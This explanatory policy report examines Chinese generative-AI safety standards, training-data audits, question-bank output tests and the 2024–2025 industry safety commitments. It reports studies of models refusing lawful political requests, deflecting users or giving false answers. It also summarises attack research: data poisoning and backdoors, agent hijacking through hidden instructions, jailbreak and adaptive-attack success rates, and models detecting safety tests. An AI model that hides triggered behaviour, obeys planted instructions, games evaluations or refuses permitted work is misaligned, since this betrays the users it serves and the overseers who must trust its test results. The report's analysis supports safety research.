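Mixing in cleaner data also helps the company pass the audits, because TC260-003 applies them to the whole training set. If the company adds another million items of which only 1% are bad, the share of bad items in the combined set falls to 2.75%. The set would then pass the manual audit without any filtering, but it would still fail a fully accurate software audit. The company has to filter all its data in any case.

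### How precise is a check of 4,000 items?

A random sample of 4,000 items gives a fairly precise estimate of the share of bad items in a training set. If 4% of the whole set is bad, the standard error is the square root of 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.3 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples will contain between 3.4% and 4.6% bad items. The precision is nearly the same for a set of a billion documents as for a set of a million.

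The unfiltered archive would pass the manual audit by luck about once in fifteen attempts. A set with 3.5% bad items would fail about once in twenty-five. These error rates are reasonable for a single honest check, but the company usually does the check itself, and TC260-003 doesn't limit how many samples it may draw. A company that drew ten separate samples from the archive would have about an even chance that at least one passed.

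The source checks may be much less precise, because none of the three documents sets a minimum sample size for them. With a sample of only 200 items, the forum would appear to meet the 5% limit about one time in six.

### Provenance, consent, copyright and annotators

Companies must be able to show where their data came from. They need a licence for open-source data, a contract for data they buy, and collection records for data they gather themselves. They must not collect from websites that forbid it through the robots exclusion protocol, a standard file that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. A company that buys data must also review the supplier's evidence of the data's source, quality and safety.

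Training data in each language and of each type, such as text or images, must come from several sources. A company that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standards don't define. The companion standard adds that each source must supply at least 1% of its type of data. If every website counted as a separate source, this would limit a company to 100 websites for all its Chinese text, far too few for a large model. The drafters probably had broader sources in mind, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

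The Interim Measures require the company to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. For sensitive personal information, it also needs separate consent. The company must give users an easy way to keep their conversations out of training, such as an option they can reach within four clicks.

Under TC260-003, a company must look for the main copyright risks before training and leave out data in which it finds an infringement. It must also put someone in charge of intellectual property and provide a channel for complaints.

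Annotators label data, for example by marking an answer as acceptable or unacceptable. The company must train and test them, and the person who labels an item can't also review it. Reviewers must approve every item labelled for safety. For other labels, they check a sample from each batch, and if they find illegal or unhealthy content, the company must discard the batch. This rule is much stricter than the 5% limit for sources, probably because labelled data shapes the model's answers more directly.

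### What changed between 2024 and 2025

| Rule | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% limit, before and after collection | Requirement | Requirement |
| Filtering of all data | Requirement | Requirement |
| Audits at 96% and 98% | Requirement for the whole training set | Reference appendix, applied separately to each type of data |
| Keyword library of 10,000 entries | Recommendation in the main text | Reference appendix |
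| Ban on using blocked information | Requirement | Dropped |
| Search for copyright problems before training | Requirement | Replaced by a general duty not to infringe |
| Public summary of the copyright-related parts of the data | Recommendation | Dropped |
| Use of a filed base model when building on another company's model | Requirement | Dropped |

The ban on blocked information covered anything that China's cybersecurity laws, regulations or policy documents require companies to block. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* points out that the October 2023 draft of TC260-003 mentioned only laws, and that adding policy made the ban broader and vaguer. Unlike the 5% limit, the ban allowed no blocked information at all. Without the ban, a company can put a source with a few blocked pages through the normal checks without having to treat those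 pages separately. Blocked material may still be unlawful to use, because the Interim Measures still require lawful sources.

The audit figures carry less weight now that they are in the reference appendix, while the pass mark for model output stayed in the main text. But the companion standard includes the same audit figures in its main text, in a chapter on evaluation methods, and a company must meet both to comply with that standard. The companion standard also restores the copyright check before training. A company that follows both standards therefore has nearly the same duties as in 2024, although GB/T 45654 only says that companies "may" use the companion standard alongside it.

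The new audits are more demanding in one respect, because a company that trains on text, images and audio must now check 4,000 items of each type, whereas TC260-003 required 4,000 in total.

Dropping the requirement to use filed base models creates a gap in data screening. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can screen the data it adds, but it often has no access to the data used to train the original model. If that model had been filed, its developer would at least have gone through an assessment.

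### Poisoned data and hazardous knowledge

Screening for prohibited content can miss poisoned data, which an attacker plants to change how a model behaves. The Standardization Administration of China describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds large amounts of wrongly labelled or irrelevant data to make the model worse overall. In the other, the attacker adds data with a particular feature so that the model gives wrong output for certain inputs. A keyword filter would let the planted text through if it contained no prohibited words.

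The manual audit is also too small to find rare items reliably. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Even if the sample includes one, a reader looking for the 31 risks may see nothing wrong with it.

An early draft of the companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), listed data poisoning separately from the 29 content risks. In the final version, companies "should" look for poisoned data and repair or remove it, but this is optional in the assessment, so a company can comply without doing it. GB/T 45654 is stricter about trained models. It requires companies to check them regularly for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and to deal with any they find.

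Regulators have since paid more attention to data poisoning. In December 2025 the CAC proposed that providers of humanlike AI services take steps to prevent it, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Its 2026 campaign against AI abuses also covered poisoning, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

Removing hazardous knowledge is a separate task, in which a developer takes out accurate technical material, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus, so that the model can't pass it on. None of the 31 risks explicitly covers such material. Screening that rejects a leaflet promoting terrorism could still pass a scientific paper on how a toxin works, because the paper is lawful, accurate and politically harmless. TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to the danger that AI could help create biological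 or chemical weapons, but it includes no test of the training data for such content.

### Do companies comply?

Outsiders have little information about the audits, because companies report the results to the regulator in the assessment report. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost no company had hired an outside agency to do the tests. Several Chinese lawyers said the rules on provenance and copyright are hard to enforce. Bit Wise also cites L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who argues that companies may train on data that breaks the rules and conceal it from regulators. This argument doesn't establish how common such concealment is.

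Alibaba lobbied for looser rules on training data in an April 2024 article. It argued for a more open approach, as long as companies respect national security, personal information and trade secrets, with more of the controls applied to the model's output. This is some evidence that the data rules burden companies, because a company that could ignore them would have less reason to ask for a change.

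Wininger (2025), in *China Launches Special Campaign*, reports that in April 2025 the regulator, the CAC, named "lax management of training corpus" as one of six problems to tackle in the first phase of a three-month campaign. The failings it listed included illegal sources, false content taken from the internet, infringement of copyright and privacy, and a lack of regular checks for illegal data. A year later, the CAC said it would examine the security of training datasets again, according to Xinhua.

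The first results of the 2026 campaign came out on 6 July. According to a summary by the law firm Merits & Tree, authorities had taken down nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, and regulators in Zhejiang had ordered improvements in training data safety and protection against poisoning. DeepSeek had added anomaly-detection software to its data collection and preparation. Digital Policy Alert (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies named in the results. The nine datasets are few compared with the more than 14,000 AI products the campaign dealt with, and they were all publicly available, so they do not show what companies hold in their private training sets.

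CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, and these private datasets are the main reason to agree. One of CSET's reasons is that companies replace models quickly, but this may matter less for training data than for output tests, since a company can screen a dataset once and use it for several models. The greater difficulty is that officials can question a finished model, but they can't tell from a good answer whether the company screened its data or only trained the model to avoid the subject.

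## Output testing and whether it amounts to red-teaming

TC260's standards require companies to test their models' answers as well as their training data. Each company asks its model questions from stored sets, called question banks, and counts the unacceptable answers for its filing report.

### The three question banks

TC260 introduced three banks in TC260-003, and GB/T 45654 keeps the same sizes and pass marks.

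| Test | Minimum size of bank | What the bank covers | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 questions | All 31 risks: at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political, related and discrimination risks, and 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Should refuse | 500 questions | The 17 political, related and discrimination risks, at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
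| Should answer | 500 questions | 13 topics, at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

For the content test, TC260-003 requires three samples of at least 1,000 questions each. People judge the answers in one sample, keyword software checks another and classifiers check the third. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass. GB/T 45654 merges the two software checks into one. Under that standard, question banks should also cover every language and output type the service offers, but their minimum size is unchanged. A service that produces text and images in Chinese and English could therefore have only about 12 questions on a given political risk for each combination of language and output type.

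The 90% pass mark is lower than the 96% required when human readers check the training data. Most questions in the bank presumably test for a listed risk, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers breaks the rules. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's unprocessed output, so filters that stop a bad answer before the user sees it shouldn't improve a company's score.

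TC260-003 required companies to meet the pass marks but only recommended a content bank of 2,000 questions. In practice the bank needed at least 1,000, since the company had to sample that many. A company that missed a pass mark could still submit its report with an explanation and a plan for meeting the requirement later. The regulator then decided whether to accept this.

In the May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China put the 90% mark only in a reference appendix, but the final version gives it more weight by including it in the main text. The 95% and 5% marks stayed in the appendix. The main text tells companies to have their models refuse "obviously extreme" questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal or unhealthy content, and answer everything else.

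### Why a model must answer political questions

Without the should-answer bank, a company could pass the other two tests with a model that refused anything remotely political. A refusal contains almost none of the 31 risks, so it would normally count as acceptable in the content test.

Nine of the 13 topics in the should-answer bank concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health, which are also grounds of discrimination on the list of risks. A model should be able to discuss women's pay, for example, without treating the subject as discriminatory.

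The China topics serve a political purpose. A chatbot that answers questions about Chinese history can give an account the government accepts, whereas a user who gets no answer may look for one elsewhere. TC260-003 made this aim fairly explicit by telling companies to check users' input in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content, a provision that GB/T 45654 dropped. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, which found that the CAC's audits of language models had "a strong focus on ensuring high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. The should-answer test measures whether the model responds, and the content test whether the response is acceptable.

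The third bank also makes commercial sense, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese geography is a poor product. But commercial reasons alone would not explain why the bank leaves out cooking, sport and most other things people ask about.

A specialised model can skip topics outside its field, but the company must then move those topics to the should-refuse bank. A medical chatbot, for instance, can leave out history, but it must then refuse questions about it. The drafters seem to prefer a refusal to an untested political answer.

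### A worked example

Suppose a company builds a content bank of exactly 2,000 questions. The minimums are 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of another 14, or 1,130 in total. The company decides how to use the other 870, and it could put all of them into a category its model handles well, such as discrimination by occupation.

Incitement to subvert the state would then have 50 questions, or 2.5% of the bank. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 25 of them, and the test allows 100 bad answers. A model that gave prohibited answers to every question on subversion and acceptable answers to the rest would score about 97.5%. If it completely failed three categories of this size, it would still score about 92.5%. If it failed four, it would have a roughly even chance of passing.

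The eight political and related risks would have 400 questions in total. A model that failed 180 of these (45%) and no others would pass the test about 19 times in 20.

The should-refuse test is much stricter about the same risks, allowing only 15 wrong answers in a sample of 300. Even so, if subversion has the minimum 20 questions out of 500, only about 12 will be in the sample. A model that answered all of them and refused everything else it should refuse would also pass about 19 times in 20. If it failed a second category of that size, it would almost certainly fail the test.

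The should-answer test has the same gap. A model could refuse all 20 questions about Chinese history and usually pass, provided it answered the rest.

These are extreme cases. Companies submit their test questions with their application, and an official would probably notice 870 questions about occupations. The CAC also tests models with its own unpublished questions. But a less lopsided question bank can still hide a weak category, because neither document sets a pass mark for individual risks.

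The result of the content test depends far more on the choice of questions than on chance. The test samples half the question bank, so a model that fails 12% of the whole bank has less than a 1% chance of passing. The company writes the questions itself, and the standards don't specify how difficult they must be. The standards also don't require the company to keep the test questions out of training, so a model may do well because it was trained on them.

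### What red-teaming means

In red-teaming, people or programs search for ways to make a model fail. If the model refuses a request, the tester changes the wording or the approach and tries again. The aim is to find weaknesses that the developer doesn't know about.

Testing with a fixed bank uses questions written beforehand, and the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next. This makes it easy to compare models or versions of the same model, but the test only finds failures that the question writers anticipated.

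Penetration testing targets the computer systems around a model, such as servers, networks and user accounts. A penetration tester might obtain a company's model weights without querying the model. In input monitoring, the company watches what users type while the service is running and tries to recognise attacks. This can block an attack, but it doesn't uncover weaknesses that no user has tried to exploit yet.

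TC260-003 has required red-teaming since February 2024 if the term covers any test with hostile prompts, as some people use it. A company can hardly test for incitement and terrorism without asking some hostile questions. But this definition ignores whether testers adapt their prompts, which can change the results considerably.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded from experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent carries them out when it reads the text. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested a Chinese model for this weakness with both fixed and adaptive attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that a fixed set of 31 publicly known attacks never succeeded against the model. A company that ran only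 those attacks would have found no weakness. CAISI then used a program that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed US models.

### Do the rules require red-teaming?

A company's pledge to red-team would add nothing new if the rules already required it. Neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654 uses the term, though a standard could require the practice without using the word. The table shows when the provisions closest to red-teaming appeared. The 2024 Commitments came out in December 2024, between the draft and the final version of GB/T 45654.

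| Provision | TC260-003 (February 2024) | Draft of GB/T 45654 (May 2024) | GB/T 45654 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring input for injection and other attacks | Requirement | Requirement | Requirement |
| Bank of questions that make the model produce risky output | Absent | Absent | Optional example |
| Regular inspection of the model for backdoors | Absent | Absent | Requirement |

The question bank in the middle row comes closest to red-teaming. In GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China define it as a collection of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". Someone has to try a question on a particular model to know whether it has this effect. The standard also describes updating the bank continuously, using it to improve the model and retesting after each change. A company that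 did all this thoroughly would be doing something very close to red-teaming.

But the standard makes this bank of prompts optional, introducing it with the words "may be adopted" and "for example". It requires companies to treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of quality during training, which they can do in other ways, such as training the model further on labelled examples of safe and unsafe answers. Even a company that builds the bank could collect prompts from public lists and keep those that work, without looking for new ones.

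Backdoor inspection is compulsory, but it covers only hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Red-teamers may look for backdoors too, but they usually look for ways to get dangerous answers by wording a request cleverly. A model with no backdoors can still have this weakness.

The oldest of these provisions requires companies to monitor for injection attacks, which slip in instructions that the system then follows against its operator's wishes. TC260-003 listed these attacks alongside conventional attacks on websites, in a section on keeping the service stable. GB/T 45654 moved the duty to its chapter on models and added data theft and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model go wrong. Companies still only have to monitor for attacks by other people.

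Another rule may discourage red-teaming by outsiders. Under TC260-003, companies were supposed to take measures such as suspending service for users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. GB/T 45654 lets each company set its own limit. An independent researcher probing a public chatbot for weaknesses looks much like an abusive user and would soon reach such a limit.

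The rules therefore don't require red-teaming, either in the current version or in the one that applied when companies signed the 2024 Commitments. Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the main drafters of both documents, seems to agree. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview in which Zhang discusses how China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

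Companies may still red-team to pass. They don't know the CAC's questions, so they have a reason to find their model's weak points before officials do. Officials with a test account could also adapt their questions to the model's answers, as a red-teamer would. But neither document requires them to.

### Political refusals in practice

Public chatbots in China must be filed with regulators, and researchers have tested models from many of the companies that run them. The researchers often used downloaded weights or an API, so their results may differ from what users of the filed chatbots see.

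Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics in 2023 and 2025. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media, and asked each one up to 100 times in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time.

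The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply more cautious or less capable in general. Pan and Xu also point out that the ChatGLM version they used came out before the Interim Measures took effect. Its lower refusal rate fits the idea that regulation raised refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, and the study can't establish the cause.

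Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Such an answer would count as a response in the should-answer test, though it ought to fail the content test as false information. Pan and Xu also found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The should-answer bank is supposed to prevent such refusals.

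In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of China as a subject on models' responses. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, in sets that were identical except for the place names and the word for the government. They put the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four US models.

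| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help organising people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests even when the activity supported the government. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone.

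Many of these refusals seem to go beyond what GB/T 45654 specifies, since a lawful petition in support of the government is not an "obviously extreme" request. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals doesn't prevent them, because it applies only to the company's own bank of questions that the model should answer. One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is that developers are cautious because they face worse consequences for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal. Their experiment can't separate this from the effects of training data or general safety training.

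In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. One reason is that the models often deflected, for example by pointing the user to official channels without helping. Deflections made up 23% of the Chinese responses and 2% of the English ones. Neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654 defines refusal, so a company may be able to count a deflection as an answer in one test and as a refusal in the other.

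Some refusals come from software around the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, conducted in Chinese through the company's API. The API sometimes returned an error message about risky content instead of an answer. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs them without this filter won't encounter these blocks.

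Models from different Chinese companies can also behave very differently. *R1dacted* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 prompts from its study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, but this count leaves out evasive and one-sided answers. Alibaba may also rely more on external filters. Liu and colleagues found that its platform blocked some requests to a later Qwen model, and they counted these as refusals.

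### Resistance to misuse

A model can refuse many requests but still comply readily when a user rewords them. Liu and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 144 political requests and an automated search that made up to 64 attempts at each request the model had refused. In preliminary results, the Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. Across all the models, those that refused most often were no harder to get around, which a fixed set of plainly worded questions would not have shown.

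The required tests give even less coverage to ordinary criminal misuse, such as writing malware or phishing emails. The should-refuse bank only has to cover discrimination and political and related risks. A company could include malware under "other content prohibited by law", but it doesn't have to. TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to the danger that AI could write malware, but does not require a test for it.

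DeepSeek's models did badly in 2025 tests for this kind of misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares three of them with four US models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions.

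These figures should be read with some caution. NIST published them with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in the result. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran downloaded weights, so its results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. But the gap is very large, and the content test is also supposed to measure the model without filters.

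CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were better than DeepSeek's, though mixed. The model's developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), helped to draft TC260-003. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI also warns that anyone who runs open weights themselves can remove the safeguards. GB/T 45654 took effect between the two evaluations, but it may not explain the improvement over DeepSeek, because CAISI was testing a different company's model.

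Other tests also show large differences between companies. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that a three-year-old public jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6.

Chinese institutions run tests of this kind too, outside the filing system. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI. CAICT also reported that attempts to induce harmful content raised an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%. AI Safety in China describes evaluations by a state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, that found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. For its 2026 tests, CAICT invited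 companies to register their models and promised to issue certificates and publish the results.

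## What the companies pledged in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to conduct red-teaming, which TC260's standards don't require. The promise is part of the 2024 Commitments. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, drafted them and published them through the AI Industry Alliance, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how companies manage AI safety. The full text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists six commitments in about a page of English. Unlike TC260's standards, it sets no sample sizes or pass marks.

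### The six commitments of 2024

In the first commitment, each company promises to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. It also promises to take appropriate safety measures when it releases models openly and to set "realistic" safety risk baselines. The text doesn't define a baseline, but the term presumably means the lowest level of safety the company will accept. Each company chooses its own baselines and doesn't promise to publish them or to delay a model that falls below them.

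A safety team may have little influence. CAICT observes that large companies usually assign AI safety to a single business department, which has trouble coordinating the IT, research and legal staff who are also involved.

The testing commitment is more concrete. The companies promise that dedicated experts will red-team their models before releasing or updating them. For large models, testing will prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities mostly concern whether a model works reliably in the fields where businesses will use it. Testers would check whether a medical assistant recommends the wrong dose, for example, but the commitment doesn't mention malware or weapons. The companies decide how much testing to do, and they don't promise to withhold a model that performs badly in testing.

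*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader version of this commitment, quoting the signatories as promising continuous testing throughout a model's lifecycle, including "alignment checks". Those words are not in AGORA's English text of the 2024 Commitments or the Chinese text of 2025, and the testing commitment did not change between the two versions. Zhang and colleagues used language models to translate source documents, which may explain the difference.

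The data commitment covers training data and "operational data", such as documents that customers upload. The companies promise to detect data poisoning, deal with it promptly and keep training data accurate and reliable. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and prevent their models from revealing it without authorisation. If a law firm uploads its contracts to an AI assistant, another customer shouldn't be able to get them by prompting the model. The commitment doesn't mention political content.

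The companies promise to monitor the software and hardware their AI runs on, carry out regular penetration tests, and report the weaknesses they find, though the text doesn't specify to whom. They also promise an emergency procedure that makes clear who is responsible for what and leads to improvements after an incident.

Under the transparency commitment, companies pledge to disclose their safety measures and explain what their models can do, which fields they suit and what their limitations are. They must also inform the public about risks, but they can do this in a service agreement, which few users read. They don't promise to publish test results.

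The last commitment covers frontier safety research. The companies promise to assess risks in new applications, such as agents and embodied AI (AI that controls robots or other machines), including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". They also promise to share their findings with the public and develop AI that helps with society's most pressing problems. The commitment does not require any particular safeguard against the risks of agents and robots.

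### Who signed

| Type of company | Signatories in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Large technology groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent |
| Newer developers of large models | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| Older AI companies | 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Cybersecurity company | 360 |
| Telecoms operators | China Mobile, China Telecom |

AGORA's English text translates these companies' legal names, so some are hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, and China Telecom through an AI subsidiary. It is unclear whether a subsidiary's signature commits the rest of the group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted Zhipu as the only Chinese frontier developer that had also signed the Seoul Commitments.

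Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They are the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Qi An-Xin and Sangfor, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them mainly develops large models. The total was still 22 in January 2026, so Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, had not signed by then.

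### What changed in July 2025

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) at the conference. The framework keeps five of the six original commitments almost word for word, rewrites the one on frontier research and adds a seventh.

| Subject | 2024 Commitments | 2025 Commitments Framework |
|---|---|---|
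| Who makes the pledge | The companies that signed | "Members" of CnAISDA |
| Safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency | Five commitments | The same five, with small changes of wording |
| Frontier risks | Assess risks in new applications such as agents and embodied AI, including bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements | Strengthen the assessment of abuse in frontier fields and prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios |
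| International cooperation | None | Take part in international discussions on AI safety and share experience of finding and reducing risks |
| Public education | None | Explain AI to the public, train people to use it and help narrow the gap between those who have access to it and those who don't |

The new wording on abuse goes further than the old text in one respect, because it includes a promise to prevent harm as well as study it. But the Framework doesn't define "frontier fields" or "high-risk scenarios", so a company could take these terms to mean biological weapons or deepfake fraud against banks.

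Concordia AI reports that Yu, speaking at the same session, warned of the misuse of advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning may indicate what the drafters had in mind. Zhang and colleagues also read the new wording as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. This reading is plausible, but it rests on the speech because the Framework does not mention any weapons.

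The revision also dropped the references to agents and embodied AI, as Concordia AI points out. It no longer mentions bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements", the last of which was the closest the 2024 text came to the danger that people might lose control of an AI system. The 2025 version is therefore stronger on people misusing AI but weaker on AI that goes wrong by itself. Companies could still look for such failures under their general promises to test models and manage risks, but they no longer explicitly pledge to do so.

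The alliance was still paying attention to agents in March 2026, when it issued a notice on the security risks of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Zhang and colleagues cite the notice.

The commitment on international cooperation is easy to keep. A company can meet most of it by sending speakers to conferences to describe its methods. The commitment doesn't require companies to give foreign researchers test results or access to their models.

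### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign the second version?

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. This would be a bad sign if true, since DeepSeek is one of China's leading developers and had signed the first version only seven months earlier. Zhang and colleagues also write that five new companies signed the 2025 text. The opposing view is that no company had yet had the chance to sign the second round, which was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

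CAICT's own documents settle most of this dispute. Its January 2026 report counts 22 companies that have signed the 2024 Commitments. These are the original 17 plus the five newcomers, so the newcomers must have signed the original pledge. The report treats the 2025 Framework separately, as a document that CAICT took the lead in releasing, and gives no signatories for it. CAICT's July 2025 notice, which contains the full Framework, doesn't list any either. The Framework's preamble presents it as a pledge by members of CnAISDA, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks.

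There is therefore no evidence of a second signing that DeepSeek could have missed. Zhang and colleagues are right that five companies joined, but they seem to have linked the signatures to the wrong document. The mistake is easy to make because the new names appeared on a CAICT website at about the same time as the Framework.

The Framework is written as a code of conduct rather than a work plan. Only the end of CAICT's notice deals with future work, where CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice. CAICT may therefore regard the companies that signed in 2024 as committed to the new version too, but neither the Framework nor the notice shows that they agreed to the additions.

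### What holds a signatory to its word

Neither version contains penalties, a complaints procedure or a way to expel a company that breaks its promises. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but no particular body has the job of overseeing them.

CnAISDA is poorly placed to do it. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that the network had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. It does have government support, which an official of the state planning agency confirmed at the Shanghai session. According to Concordia AI, this was the first public confirmation.

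CAICT is responsible for this work, and promised in its July 2025 notice to use disclosure and "test verification". CAICT drafted the pledge and runs the secretariat of the alliance that published it, so it has an interest in showing that the pledge works. It also needs the companies' cooperation, so it has little reason to embarrass them.

### What the companies have disclosed

CAICT began collecting information from companies in March 2025 and published the results on a website that July. By its count, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the six original commitments, including how they structure safety teams, set risk baselines, conduct red-teaming and handle emergencies. At least four of the 22 signatories therefore disclosed nothing in that round. CAICT's report doesn't name the 18, so readers can't tell from it whether DeepSeek was one of them.

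Concordia AI judged the disclosures to be fairly generic, with little detail about what individual companies do. The companies disclosed that they have red-teaming methods, but not which models they tested, what they looked for or what they found.

CAICT's January 2026 report gives more specific examples of what signatories do:

- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure, services and applications.
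- Alibaba has set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property, which apply throughout a product's life.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it.
- Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software components for security weaknesses.

These examples mostly concern company organisation and conventional cybersecurity. CAICT explains how a company should do red-teaming but doesn't name a Chinese company as an example. To show how a developer can set limits for frontier risks, it uses OpenAI's framework, which covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAICT wants to promote Chinese practice, so it would probably have chosen a Chinese example if it had a good one.

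The report isn't an independent assessment. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all of them signatories, for their help with it.

Testing the model itself would be one of the strongest ways to check a company's disclosure. In January 2026, CAICT still described such testing as something the industry could do in future to verify disclosures. CAICT has the means to do it, having built a safety benchmark of over a million test items with more than 30 other organisations. In 2025 they expanded the benchmark to include frontier risks.

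CAICT's voluntary safety evaluations could put some pressure on companies, because CAICT promised to publish the 2026 results. But ChinAI notes that most reported results from earlier tests are anonymous, which protects companies that do badly. A company that expects a poor result can presumably also choose not to register. And testing a finished model can't establish whether its developer red-teamed it before release, as the signatories promised to do.

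### Outside assessments

Foreign tests have the same limitation. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, five months after it signed, and the model complied with nearly all malicious requests in the US government's jailbreak tests. The result suggests that DeepSeek did little red-teaming for this kind of misuse or didn't act on what it found. It doesn't show that DeepSeek broke its pledge, because the company had promised only to test its models, not to achieve a particular result.

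According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but hasn't released the results. If so, its testing covers dangers that the pledge doesn't mention, but not releasing the results fits poorly with the promise to share safety research with the public.

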